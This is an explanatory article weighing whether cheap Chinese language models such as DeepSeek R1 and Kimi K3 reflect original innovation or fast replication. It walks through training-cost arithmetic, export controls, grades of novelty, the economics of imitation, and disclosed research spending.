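# Is Low-Cost Chinese AI Innovation or Fast Replication? How to Judge the Evidence

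## The dispute and the background it needs

Since late 2024, several Chinese companies have released large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that come close to the best American ones at a much lower stated cost. Few observers dispute this, but they disagree about the explanation. Some see original research, while others see quick and cheap copying of things American companies had already shown to be possible. Two releases, eighteen months apart, brought this argument among specialists to the public.

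The Hangzhou company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. According to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026), R1 was broadly level in mathematics and science with o1, a reasoning model from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million tokens (pieces of text) of output, compared with OpenAI's $60 for o1-preview. R1 was built on V3, and DeepSeek put the computing cost of training V3 at about $5.6 million, far below the usual estimates for comparable American models. Investors concluded that AI might need fewer chips than they had assumed. Nvidia, the main maker of those chips, lost 17% of its market value on 27 January, the largest one-day dollar loss of any company in US stock market history.

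Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world, behind two American models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and Moonshot acknowledged on its Kimi blog that K3 trailed both. The S&P 500 index fell 1.5%, as it had over R1, but this time the heaviest losses fell on other Chinese developers: Zhipu AI dropped 35% and MiniMax 17%. Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank, suggests that investors saw R1 as news about the cost of producing AI, and K3 as one more supplier entering the market at the going price. He also warns that both falls coincided with company earnings reports, and the second with a wider sell-off in chip shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. Share prices reflect expected profits, so they are poor evidence on whether DeepSeek or Moonshot invented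 anything.

The innovation explanation is that Chinese laboratories are doing original research and have found new, cheaper ways to build and run models. The replication explanation is that they are fast followers, which reach a known capability soon after someone else has shown it is possible, and that their costs are low mostly because they go second. Press coverage of K3 contained both explanations. In *China just erased America's AI lead*, Axios said that the American lead had gone, but also that K3 might owe a good deal to American technology, through copied model outputs and smuggled Nvidia chips.

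The frontier is the highest capability any released model has reached by a given date. The lag is the time between the first model reaching some level of capability and the follower's model matching it.

### How developers build a model, and what they pay for

A language model works on tokens, which are short words or parts of longer ones. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, or weights, the numbers that training adjusts. R1 has 671 billion parameters and K3 has 2.8 trillion.

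A component called attention relates each token to the others in the input, and further layers then process each token separately. In most of the models at issue, these further layers use a mixture of experts, in which each layer holds many alternative blocks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to only a few. K3 uses 16 of 896 experts per token, and R1 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters. The number of parameters used matters more for cost than the total, because idle parameters take up memory but do no arithmetic.

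Building starts with pre-training. The developer runs an enormous quantity of text through the model, has it predict each next token, and shifts the parameters a little to make the correct token more probable. The DeepSeek team, in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), gives the scale for the larger of its newest models, V4-Pro: 33 trillion tokens. Engineers estimate the compute, the amount of calculation, with a rule of thumb:

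compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The 6 comes from two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out the correction. For V4-Pro, with 49 billion active parameters, this gives 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion, or roughly 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps that chips perform. The rule omits some of the computation for attention, so it is accurate only to about the order of magnitude. Dividing the FLOP by the speed a chip sustains in practice gives chip-hours, and multiplying those by an hourly rent gives dollars. DeepSeek's figure for V3 is a number of this kind. It covers the final training run, which produced the released model, and excludes the research and trial runs before it.

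A pre-trained model continues text, and post-training teaches it to answer questions and carry out tasks. For V4, the DeepSeek team first trained separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics, coding and following instructions. Each specialist was trained on curated examples and then through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and training adjusts it towards those that score well. A single model then learned from all the specialists by writing its own answers, while training moved its token probabilities towards the ones the specialists assigned. Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation. Here it was an ordinary step inside one company, but the term is also used in the accusation that Chinese developers trained on the outputs of American models without permission.

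Post-training alone can improve a model a lot. On its Kimi blog, Moonshot describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as K3 with a much larger post-training budget, and reports gains in every area it tested. Developers spend this budget on compute for the model's many attempts at tasks, and on the tasks, test environments and graders used to score those attempts.

Inference is the use of the finished model, and each use costs money. By the same rule of thumb, V4-Pro needs about 100 billion operations for each token it produces. Attention over a long input adds more work, which can make up most of the total. Attention uses a key-value cache, which holds data for every token already read and so grows with the length of the text. With a million tokens of input, V4-Pro needs 27% of the computation per token and 10% of the cache that its predecessor V3.2 needed, even though it has more active parameters. Low-cost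 inference is a separate achievement from low-cost training, though public argument often confuses the two.

Customers pay for inference by the token, and the price per token is only loosely tied to the developer's cost. It also doesn't determine what a task costs the customer, because models use different numbers of tokens. K3's listed price for output is half that of GPT-5.6 Sol, but K3 produced about 130 million tokens on the Artificial Analysis tests, against a median of 63 million for other models. Running all the tests cost $2,437 with K3, 29% less than the $3,443 it cost with GPT-5.6 Sol. With Grok 4.5, a slightly weaker model from the American company xAI, it cost $640. "Low-cost Chinese AI" is therefore a doubtful description of K3, though it was a fair one of R1 in January 2025.

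### Open weights

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. DeepSeek, Moonshot and most of their Chinese rivals release their main models this way, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their best models on their own servers and sell access. Moonshot released K3's weights, a 1.56-terabyte download, on 27 July 2026, according to the Taiwanese technology site TechNews (*月之暗面公開 Kimi K3 模型權重，成本效益高衝擊美國閉源陣營*, 2026).

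The term "open" does not cover a model's training data or full development process, and a licence may limit use. Moonshot released a technical report and some of its training software with K3, but users must follow the company's own licence, as the Chinese news report 凤凰网科技's *Kimi K3正式开源* (2026) notes. Even without licence limits, few customers could run a model of this size. Moonshot itself paused new subscriptions within days of the launch because it lacked the capacity to serve them.

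Outsiders can inspect and test an open-weight Chinese model and read how its developers say they built it, but they can do little of that with a closed American model. When a method first appears in a DeepSeek paper, the public record therefore can't show whether an American laboratory was already using it privately or had never thought of it.

### What the export controls restrict

The United States limits the hardware that Chinese companies can buy. In October 2022 it imposed controls on the most powerful chips for training language models and on the equipment used to make them. Rules issued in October 2023 closed loopholes in the first set. Since 17 November 2023, exporters have also needed a licence to sell advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the buyer is located. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office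 that runs the controls, restates this requirement in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

In 2026 the United States loosened some of its chip export controls and tightened others. In January the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that the government would refuse licences for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200. Officials now review those sales to China case by case, on conditions including a limit on shipments there to half of what American customers have received. Applications for stronger chips still face a presumption of denial. A November rule covers rented computing power. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), since 19 November exporters have needed a licence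 to supply advanced chips to data centres in any country that provide significant compute to companies with headquarters in China.

Before the November rule, the controls on physical exports did not cover Chinese companies that used American chips through the cloud. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that a member of Congress complained about this when he introduced a bill on the subject. V3, R1, K3 and K3.1 Pro all came out before the rule, so a Chinese laboratory with access to strong American chips in those years was not necessarily breaking the law. Some chips were smuggled into China. Others were legal, weaker versions such as Nvidia's H20, on which Moonshot published speed tests of one of K3's components.

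Both sides cite the controls. Those who see innovation argue that scarcity drove it, because engineers who cannot buy more chips have good reason to look for methods that need fewer. Those who see replication point to leaks in the controls and doubt that chips were as scarce as they seemed.

### The developers and their models

Chinese developers started behind. ChatGPT appeared one month after the first controls and surprised much of the Chinese industry, according to *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford University's AI institute, HAI. The brief also describes how many Chinese laboratories at first built on Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. DeepSeek released R1 a little over two years after ChatGPT appeared.

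The Chinese companies differ widely, so evidence about one does not automatically apply to another. DeepSeek might be inventive and a competitor derivative, or the reverse. DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a quantitative hedge fund. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI and Knowledge Atlas, came out of Tsinghua University and makes the GLM models. Moonshot AI makes Kimi. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud group, makes Qwen, which it was developing long before DeepSeek became famous. Baidu, known for its search engine, kept its models closed at first and later released the weights of some of them. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, adds ByteDance, Tencent, Huawei, MiniMax and others, and contrasts them with an American frontier that he sees as a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. He also includes the food-delivery company Meituan, which released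 a model in June 2026 that it had trained entirely on Chinese chips.

Seven models come up again and again in the argument.

| Model | Release | Total parameters | American models of the same period |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V2 | May 2024 | 236 billion | GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 |
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| DeepSeek R1 (V3 with reasoning training) | 20 January 2025 | 671 billion | OpenAI o1 |
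| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1 trillion | Claude Opus 4, GPT-4.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 (Pro version) | preview, first half of 2026 | 1.6 trillion | GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (K3 with more post-training) | 23 October 2026 | 2.8 trillion | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra |

The GPT models and o1 come from OpenAI, Claude from Anthropic, Gemini from Google and Llama from Meta. The right-hand column changes fast, so a claim that a Chinese model has "caught up" can go out of date quickly. A few days after K3's launch, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which overtook it. When K3.1 Pro came out in October, the programmer Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Artificial Analysis had scored it 55, above GPT-6 Astra at 53 and below Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. No model with open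 or promised open weights had come so close to the top before.

### The questions to ask

Answering narrower questions can settle the dispute, and the order in which they are answered matters. Another strong model release from Hangzhou or Beijing will not settle it, because we would expect one whether Chinese labs are innovating or replicating quickly.

1. What counts as innovation? Hardly any method in this field comes from nowhere, and a real improvement on someone else's idea is neither a copy nor an invention from scratch.
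2. What did the model cost, once the experiments and failed runs are on the bill along with the final training run?
3. How far would the cost have fallen anyway? The compute needed for a given level of capability drops every year, for everybody.
4. Where did the attention methods come from?
5. Who first devised the rest of the architecture, and the optimiser, the procedure that updates the parameters during training?
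6. Who worked out how to train models to reason?
7. Did the developer copy capability from another company's model? Good methods may not be the whole explanation if it did.
8. How large is the lag, and on which tests?
9. Which Chinese methods have other laboratories adopted, the American ones included?
10. Does a company that has been following have the chips, money and people to lead?

Each question applies to American laboratories too. They borrow from published work and from one another, and the closed ones leave much less evidence of what they borrowed.

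## Deciding what counts as innovation

A large language model combines dozens of techniques, and its developers take most of them from earlier published work. Judging each technique by how far it departs from what was already public therefore works better than asking whether the whole model is original or copied, which rarely gets a useful answer. Five grades cover most cases: copying, reimplementation, improvement, new method and new direction.

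### Five grades of novelty

Copying means taking someone else's finished work and using it with little change. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 with some extra training to remove Chinese political censorship. DeepSeek's licence allows this, so copying needn't involve wrongdoing. Copying is easy to establish with open-weight models, because anyone can compare their parameters. Training starts from random values, so two models trained separately end up with very different parameters even when their designs are identical, and close agreement means that one model descends from the other.

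In a reimplementation, a developer builds its own version of a known design from published descriptions. OpenAI described GPT-3 in 2020 and kept the model on its own servers. Two years later, Meta trained OPT-175B, with the same number of parameters, to give researchers an equivalent model. Meta reported that OPT-175B roughly matched GPT-3's performance with about one-seventh of the carbon footprint. A follower with newer chips can evidently build a comparable model more cheaply without a new idea. The signs of a reimplementation are separately trained parameters, a design from an earlier paper, and performance close to the original's.

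An improvement keeps the known method and makes it measurably better. Until 2022 developers spent most of their extra compute on making models bigger. Researchers at DeepMind, a Google AI laboratory, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and concluded that parameters and training tokens should grow at the same rate. They then built Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. It beat their earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters but only 300 billion training tokens. The rule of thumb for compute gives 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP for Chinchilla and 5.0 × 10²³ for Gopher, so compute explains little of the difference. Claims of improvement need this kind of comparison. Researchers often use an ablation, a test that removes or swaps one component and keeps everything else the same. Without an ablation, a better score may only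 reflect more data or a longer run.

A new method solves a known problem by a mechanism that nobody had described before. LoRA, which Microsoft researchers published in 2021, is a good example. Adapting a trained model to a special task used to mean adjusting all of its parameters. LoRA leaves them alone and adds a correction to each large table of weights, W, by multiplying two narrow tables:

W′ = W + B × A

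If W has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, it holds 100 million numbers. If B has 10 columns and A has 10 rows, together they hold 200,000, so training adjusts 500 times fewer numbers. LoRA resembles a 2019 method in which Google researchers inserted small trainable layers into otherwise fixed models. Placing a technique in this grade requires searching the earlier literature for similar methods and checking that the technique works outside the model it first appeared in. The best-known Chinese candidate is DeepSeek's latent attention, which stores the key-value cache in compressed form.

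A new direction changes what the rest of the field works on. The standard example is the Transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017 and which underlies nearly all of today's language models. Earlier translation systems read a sentence one word after another, so each step had to wait for the last. The Transformer used attention to relate all the words at once, which suited chips that do many calculations in parallel. Even this example borrowed an important part, since researchers in Montreal had added attention to a sequential translation model in 2014.

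The evidence that work has opened a new direction is what other researchers do afterwards, and that takes time to appear. In 2017 the Transformer was a better translation system, trained for three and a half days on eight chips. Its wider importance became clear only after OpenAI and Google began building general language models on it in 2018. It is too early to conclude that DeepSeek's or Moonshot's work from 2025 and 2026 has opened a new direction, or to rule it out.

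These grades measure novelty against the public record. If a closed laboratory had used latent attention earlier without publishing it, DeepSeek would still have invented it independently, but not first.

### What imitation costs

Imitation is not necessarily cheap. In *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, the American economist Mansfield describes the first study to measure its cost, which he published with Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner in 1981. They gathered data on 48 new products from major chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms in the north-eastern United States. Rivals had already imitated 34 of the products, and the innovating firms supplied detailed estimates for the other 14. The costs covered the stages from applied research to building a plant and starting marketing. On average, imitation cost 65% as much as the original innovation and took 70% as long.

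The ratio of imitation cost to innovation cost varied widely among the products, and for about half of them it was either below 0.40 or above 0.90. For about one in seven, imitating cost at least as much as innovating, often because the innovator had practical know-how that its patents did not disclose.

If language models behaved like these products, going second would typically save about a third. DeepSeek reportedly claims a far larger saving. Zhang reports in *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* that, according to the minutes of a 2026 investor meeting, DeepSeek used about one-twentieth of the compute that leading American companies used for comparable results. The company has not confirmed the minutes, which also place it 12 to 18 months behind, and compute is only part of the total cost. Still, the typical saving from going second cannot explain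 a twentyfold reduction. Better methods, the general fall in costs over time, or capability taken from other companies' models would have to account for the rest. One weakness of the comparison is that Mansfield's firms had to build factories, while much of the knowledge behind a language model is available in papers and downloadable files.

Some Chinese laboratories reportedly buy training data that American developers have already used. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the "Months Behind" Myth in LLM Labs* collects accounts from people in the Chinese industry, who say many laboratories start from one of DeepSeek's open models and then concentrate on post-training. By these accounts, an American developer might pay about $10 million for expertly labelled examples and a month or two of exclusive use, after which Chinese developers buy part of the same set for $1 million to $2 million.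 Some combine this data with distillation, aiming for 80% to 90% of the capability at a tenth to a fifth of the cost. AI Proem acknowledges that these anecdotes are unverified. It also doubts that they are the full explanation, because the published reports on Kimi K2 and GLM-5 describe substantial engineering by the laboratories themselves, including software for running reinforcement learning at scale.

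Following well takes research ability too. *Innovation and Learning* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1989) pointed out that firms also do research to learn from competitors, universities and government laboratories. When there is more to learn from others, a firm may therefore have reason to spend more on its own research, whereas economists used to assume that firms would spend less if rivals could easily pick up the results. *Absorptive Capacity* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1990) gave this ability to learn its name, and defines it as the ability to recognise the value of outside information, assimilate it and put it to commercial use. It depends largely on what the firm already knows. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, made a similar point when he said that Nvidia's chips contain no secrets in theory, but that a newcomer would need years to build a team that could match the next generation.

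Arora, Cohen and Cunningham (2018), in *Inventive Capabilities in the Division of Innovative Labor*, add that outside knowledge is more valuable to firms that can invent, because they use it in their own inventions. This weakens two common arguments about China. Strong researchers and a large research budget don't prove that a laboratory is inventing, since a good imitator needs them too. A laboratory that relies heavily on American papers may still be able to invent, because inventors get the most out of other people's work.

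An older account of Chinese industry falls between the two explanations. In *Run of the Red Queen* (2011), the political scientists Dan Breznitz and Michael Murphree argued that Chinese technology firms had become very good at innovating behind the frontier. The firms kept pace without originating the next product by redesigning and recombining products that others had invented and making them more cheaply. Breznitz and Murphree considered this a real economic strength. They attributed it partly to uncertainty about what the authorities would allow, which made long research projects risky and quick returns attractive. Their account fits the trade in second-hand training data well, but it fits DeepSeek less well because Liang used his hedge fund's money for architecture research when most Chinese companies were reusing the design of Meta's Llama.

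### Methods, products and capabilities

In a 1975 paper, James Utterback and William Abernathy distinguished changes in what a firm sells from changes in how the firm makes it. They argued that firms in a new industry compete first on product performance, then on sales and variety, and finally on cost, by which time most innovation is in the production process. On this view, a company that supplies a known capability for much less money may well be innovating, provided the saving comes from its own process and not from cheaper chips or a rival's work.

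An innovation in language models can be a method (a way of building or running a model), a product (something people can use) or a capability (something a model can do). Any of the three can be new without the others, as these releases show.

| Release | Method | Product | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (Google, 2017) | New | None | Better translation |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | Mostly known, at far larger scale | Paid access for developers | New: learned tasks from a few examples in its input |
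| ChatGPT (OpenAI, 2022) | Published by OpenAI months earlier | New | Close to OpenAI's existing models |
| DeepSeek V2 (2024) | New form of attention | Very low price | Not new |

Many disagreements about Chinese models come from mixing these columns. A critic who calls R1 derivative and an admirer who calls it innovative can both be right. The critic usually means that OpenAI's o1 had already shown the capability, while the admirer may be thinking of R1's published method or of the product. Neowin's *Google AI chief warns China is only months behind Western models*, for example, credits DeepSeek with being first to give free users a reasoning model.

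In an interview translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the leading Chinese neuroscientist Mu-ming Poo agreed with the critics that R1 was not a breakthrough "from 0 to 1" like the Transformer. He called it development "from 1 to 100" at unprecedented speed, and argued that this could have the greater impact. That is a claim about effects, though, and a technology can have a large impact even if its latest supplier invented little.

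Capabilities also differ by field. Gul describes Seedance, the video generator from TikTok's owner ByteDance, as one of the most capable systems of its kind. He suggests that different Chinese companies may lead in different areas without any of them overtaking the American leaders overall. The source of novelty may also be changing. Yao Shunyu of the Chinese internet company Tencent thinks AI research long consisted mainly of finding methods, with one system for translation and another for the board game Go, but that the emphasis is now shifting to finding problems (Sun, 2026). If so, judging only techniques will miss some of the most original work, which will lie in choosing what to train a model to do.

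### Hassabis's standard and Liang's

The best-known test of Chinese originality comes from Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind and its chief executive until August 2026. On a CNBC podcast in January 2026, he said that Chinese models might be only months behind and that their makers had shown they could catch up. He then asked whether they could "innovate something new beyond the frontier", such as "a new transformer", and said nobody had shown this yet. TechCentral.ie's *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reports that he attributed this more to "mindset" than to technological limits, and thought scientific breakthroughs were much harder than catching up.

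Hassabis ran a direct competitor of the companies he was judging, but his question is fair. However, it combines two tests. Going beyond the frontier concerns capability, while the Transformer was mainly a new method. GPT-3 went beyond the frontier with an architecture that Google had invented. A Chinese laboratory could likewise take the lead with known methods, or publish a method that others used to take the lead.

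Liang had set his own standard eighteen months earlier, and it was harsher in some ways. In a July 2024 interview with a Chinese business publication, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, he said that "the real gap is the difference between originality and imitation", rather than the year or two by which people often said China was behind. He estimated that the best Chinese developers needed twice the compute for the same result because of weaker model design and training, and twice again because they used data less efficiently, or four times in all. He called DeepSeek's V2 "quite ordinary" by the standard of daily American innovation, and thought it surprised Silicon Valley only because a Chinese company had joined in as a contributor.

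For Liang, originality begins with working on the model's structure and adding to shared knowledge, regardless of who has the most advanced models. V2 meets that standard but not Hassabis's. Liang also thought the habit of following had economic causes. CGTN (2025), the Chinese state broadcaster, quotes him calling innovation "expensive and inefficient" and saying that it thrives only once an economy is sufficiently developed.

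By 2026 his emphasis had changed. In the unconfirmed minutes, he attributes all the differences in talent, models and applications to computing power. This may be a sign that DeepSeek had closed the gap in ideas, or it may be a fundraiser's case for money to buy chips. Either way, Hassabis's explanation fits DeepSeek poorly. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, the leaked discussion describes management trying to leave researchers about half their working time for projects of their own choosing. That is unusual among Chinese technology companies, so a remark about the national mindset could still be true of many of DeepSeek's rivals.

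### Applying the standard to American laboratories

Gul lists seven American companies that build their own models: OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. If Hassabis's standard is read strictly, as requiring a new method as influential as the Transformer, Google is the only one of the seven that clearly met it between mid-2017 and January 2026, with the Transformer itself.

OpenAI qualifies under a looser reading. GPT-3 showed that a large enough text predictor could do tasks it had not been specifically trained for, and o1 started a race to build reasoning models. Anthropic's best candidate is probably constitutional AI, its 2022 method of training a model with another model's feedback, given according to written principles. The method was new, but it did not redirect the field as the Transformer did. The other four have done important work on chips, software and open-weight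 models, but none has an obvious candidate of this rank in the public record.

American companies also followed one another. Huxiu's *DeepMind往事* (2026), an essay by a member of a Chinese AI laboratory, acknowledges that much of the author's field in China follows or imitates DeepMind. It also recounts how OpenAI overtook Google by betting on the Transformer, which Google had invented, and combining it with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns from people's preferences between its answers. Researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind had published an early version of that technique together in 2017. After ChatGPT came out, Google became the fast follower, hurrying out a chatbot and merging its two AI laboratories to catch up, even though it had invented the underlying architecture.

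Hassabis was right that there had been no Chinese Transformer, but a rough calculation suggests that this would probably be true even if the two countries' laboratories were equally good. Between mid-2017 and January 2026 the seven American companies put in about 50 laboratory-years (some 8.5 each for the five older ones, 5 for Anthropic and 3 for xAI). One such breakthrough in that time is a rate of 0.02 per laboratory-year, and two is a rate of 0.04. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba's Qwen team had put in about 15 laboratory-years between them, so at the American rate they would be expected to produce 0.3 to 0.6 breakthroughs. If breakthroughs are rare and independent, the chance of seeing none is e^(−0.3) to e^(−0.6), or 74% to 55%.

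The result depends on which companies one counts. Ten Chinese companies with five years each would also have 50 laboratory-years, and the chance of no breakthrough would drop to between 14% and 37%. Counting only from the Transformer onward raises the American breakthrough rate, while treating a young company as equal to Google ignores Google's far larger staff and compute. The record is too short to show that Chinese laboratories can't originate a new direction, and it contains no evidence that they can.

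Work on one open problem could supply such evidence. Today's models stop learning when training ends, and researchers in both countries are looking for a way to let them keep learning in use. According to the unofficial transcript of the DeepSeek meeting that Momentum Works translated, Liang told investors that nobody had yet made a method work and that exploring the question takes ideas and very few chips. If he is right about the chips, export controls would do little to slow a Chinese laboratory's search, though it would still need compute to turn a discovery into a leading model.

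## Working out what a model cost

People often compare the $5.6 million that DeepSeek gave for V3 with American budgets of a hundred million dollars or more. Such a figure is a number of chip-hours multiplied by an hourly price. To check it, a reader needs to know what work the hours cover, whether the number of hours is plausible, and where the price came from, since it is often an assumption. Most misleading comparisons set the cost of one stage of a model's training against another company's whole budget.

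### V3's $5.6 million

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists the hours for three stages of training. All three ran on the H800, a chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market to comply with the export controls. The H800 calculates as fast as Nvidia's H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly.

| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
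| Teaching the model to handle inputs of up to 128,000 tokens | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

DeepSeek's figure of 2.664 million chip-hours for pre-training is believable. It ran 2,048 chips and needed about 3.7 days per trillion tokens, or some 54 days in total. By the rule of thumb for compute, pre-training took 6 × 37 billion active parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. To do that in 2.664 million chip-hours, each chip had to sustain about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, which is 23% of the H800's top speed in the 8-bit number format that DeepSeek used for much of the work. Denain and Wu (2026) assume 15% to 35% when they estimate pre-training costs for other Chinese models in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, a study for the research institute Epoch AI. The formulas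 in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) predict about 2.5 million hours for a model of V3's design, which is also close to DeepSeek's figure.

The dollar figure is less certain than the hours. The same formulas give a cost of only $2.9 million, because they use a price of about $1.16 an hour instead of $2. DeepSeek based its $2 on rental prices, although it mostly runs its own data centres and so probably didn't pay that rent. At the $1.50 to $3 an hour that Denain and Wu allow for, V3's hours would cost between $4.2 million and $8.4 million.

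DeepSeek states openly that the total excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". The policy analyst Gregory Allen stressed this in *Written Testimony* to a committee of the US House of Representatives, where he objected to comparing V3's $5 million with the hundreds of millions that American firms spend. He was right about the experiments, but he also told the committee that the figure excluded post-training, when it includes 5,000 hours of it. Less obviously, the table omits the cost of building an early model in the R1 series, from which V3 learned some of its reasoning.

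### R1's $294,000

DeepSeek published no training cost when it released R1 in January 2025. The figure came out that September, when *Nature* published a revised account by Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, with a supplement on costs. DeepSeek's own edition of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), contains the same cost breakdown.

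DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero, an experimental model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone. This took 512 H800 chips about 198 hours, or 101,000 chip-hours. Creating example answers for R1 to learn from took another 5,000 chip-hours. Training R1 itself took the same 512 chips about 80 hours, or 41,000 chip-hours. The total is 147,000 chip-hours, which comes to $294,000 at $2 per chip-hour.

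The $294,000 is only part of R1's cost because DeepSeek built R1 on V3, as Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* pointed out when the supplement appeared. Anyone starting from nothing would also have to pay for V3's pre-training and its extension to longer inputs. That brings the total to about 2.93 million chip-hours, or $5.9 million, of which the $294,000 is 5%.

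TechSpot's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K* cited the figure alongside a 2023 remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that training his company's foundation models cost "much more" than $100 million. Altman was talking about whole models, while DeepSeek's figure covers only the reasoning stage of R1's training. TechSpot also gave the training time as 80 hours, which leaves out R1-Zero, the model that used more than two-thirds of the chip-hours.

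The cost table leaves out experiments too. Before the full-size runs, DeepSeek tried its approach on a 30-billion-parameter model, using older Nvidia A100 chips. It mentions this work in the supplement but gives no hours or price for it, and the table has no line for failed runs.

### Experiments, chips and staff

A developer runs many smaller experiments before choosing which design to train. It also pays for failed runs, for generating training data and for models it never releases. Companies rarely publish these costs, but MiniMax and Z.ai had to disclose their spending on research compute when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026.

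Denain and Wu used the listing documents to estimate how much of that money went on final training runs. They compared about a year of each company's research compute spending with the models it released over a year starting one quarter later, since spending comes before release. They converted each model's FLOP into dollars using the chip's speed and a range of assumptions about how busy the chips were and what they cost to rent. They estimated that final runs took 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that they took 9.6% of OpenAI's $5 billion in 2024.

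These estimates have wide margins of error. About 40% of MiniMax's final-run total is the estimated cost of one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have been anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without MiniMax's video models, final runs fall to about 12% of its research compute spending. Z.ai's spending figure covers only the computing it bought from other companies, not its own hardware. Even so, final runs were a small part of research compute at all three companies.

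If DeepSeek's spending followed the same pattern, the $5.9 million for V3 and R1 together would imply $26 million to $61 million of research compute. This is only an analogy, because DeepSeek has not published its research spending and these shares describe a company's output over a year rather than a pair of models. That range still gives a better idea of what the two models cost to develop than $5.6 million does.

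If a company replicates ideas that others have shown to work, it should be able to skip many experiments and spend a larger share of its compute on final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction, but only if the estimate for its video model is about right. Z.ai does not, since its share is close to OpenAI's. Epoch AI concludes in a separate analysis that ideas spreading from richer laboratories have not removed the need for experiments at either company. Three companies are too few to settle the question. A developer could still have saved money by training on another company's model outputs, but that accusation needs separate evidence.

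SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, started from hardware instead. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer, the hedge fund it grew out of, shared about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips. These included some 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, and most of the rest were apparently the weaker H20. The report estimated that the servers cost about $1.6 billion to buy and $944 million to operate. On these numbers, the H800s alone could have completed V3's final training run in under 12 days.

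Replacing $5.6 million with $1.6 billion as the cost of V3 would be a mistake, because High-Flyer also used the chips for trading, and DeepSeek used them for research, serving customers and other models. The $2 hourly rent already includes a share of the cost of buying the hardware, so adding the purchase price would count the chips twice.

The estimate also deserves caution. Patel and colleagues give the number of chips as what they believe, and are firm only that hardware spending exceeded $500 million. One of their guesses has held up poorly. They suggested that DeepSeek left R1's compute out of its first paper because the amount would reveal more chips than the company's account allowed. The supplement later reported 147,000 chip-hours, or about 12 days on 512 chips. Unpublished experiments may have used far more, but the training itself did not need a large hidden cluster.

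Staff are the other missing cost. Patel and colleagues counted about 150 employees at DeepSeek and reported that it allegedly offered promising candidates more than $1.3 million. MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) lists $68.9 million in pay, including shares, for its 568 employees, or about $243,000 each per year. At that rate, 150 people would cost $36 million a year, more than six times the cost of V3's final run.

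Compute still costs these companies more than people do. MiniMax spent $296.9 million on research and development in those six months, up from $124.3 million a year earlier, and attributes the rise mainly to cloud services for training. Z.ai's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) gives research spending of 2.13 billion yuan, about $317 million, and total pay of 482 million yuan for 981 employees. Even if every employee at both companies worked in research, at least three-quarters of the research money would have gone to something other than pay. Z.ai's research spending grew by 45% in 2025, to 3.18 billion yuan, according to CnTechPost's *Chinese AI star Zhipu sees wider loss on R&D spending* (2026).

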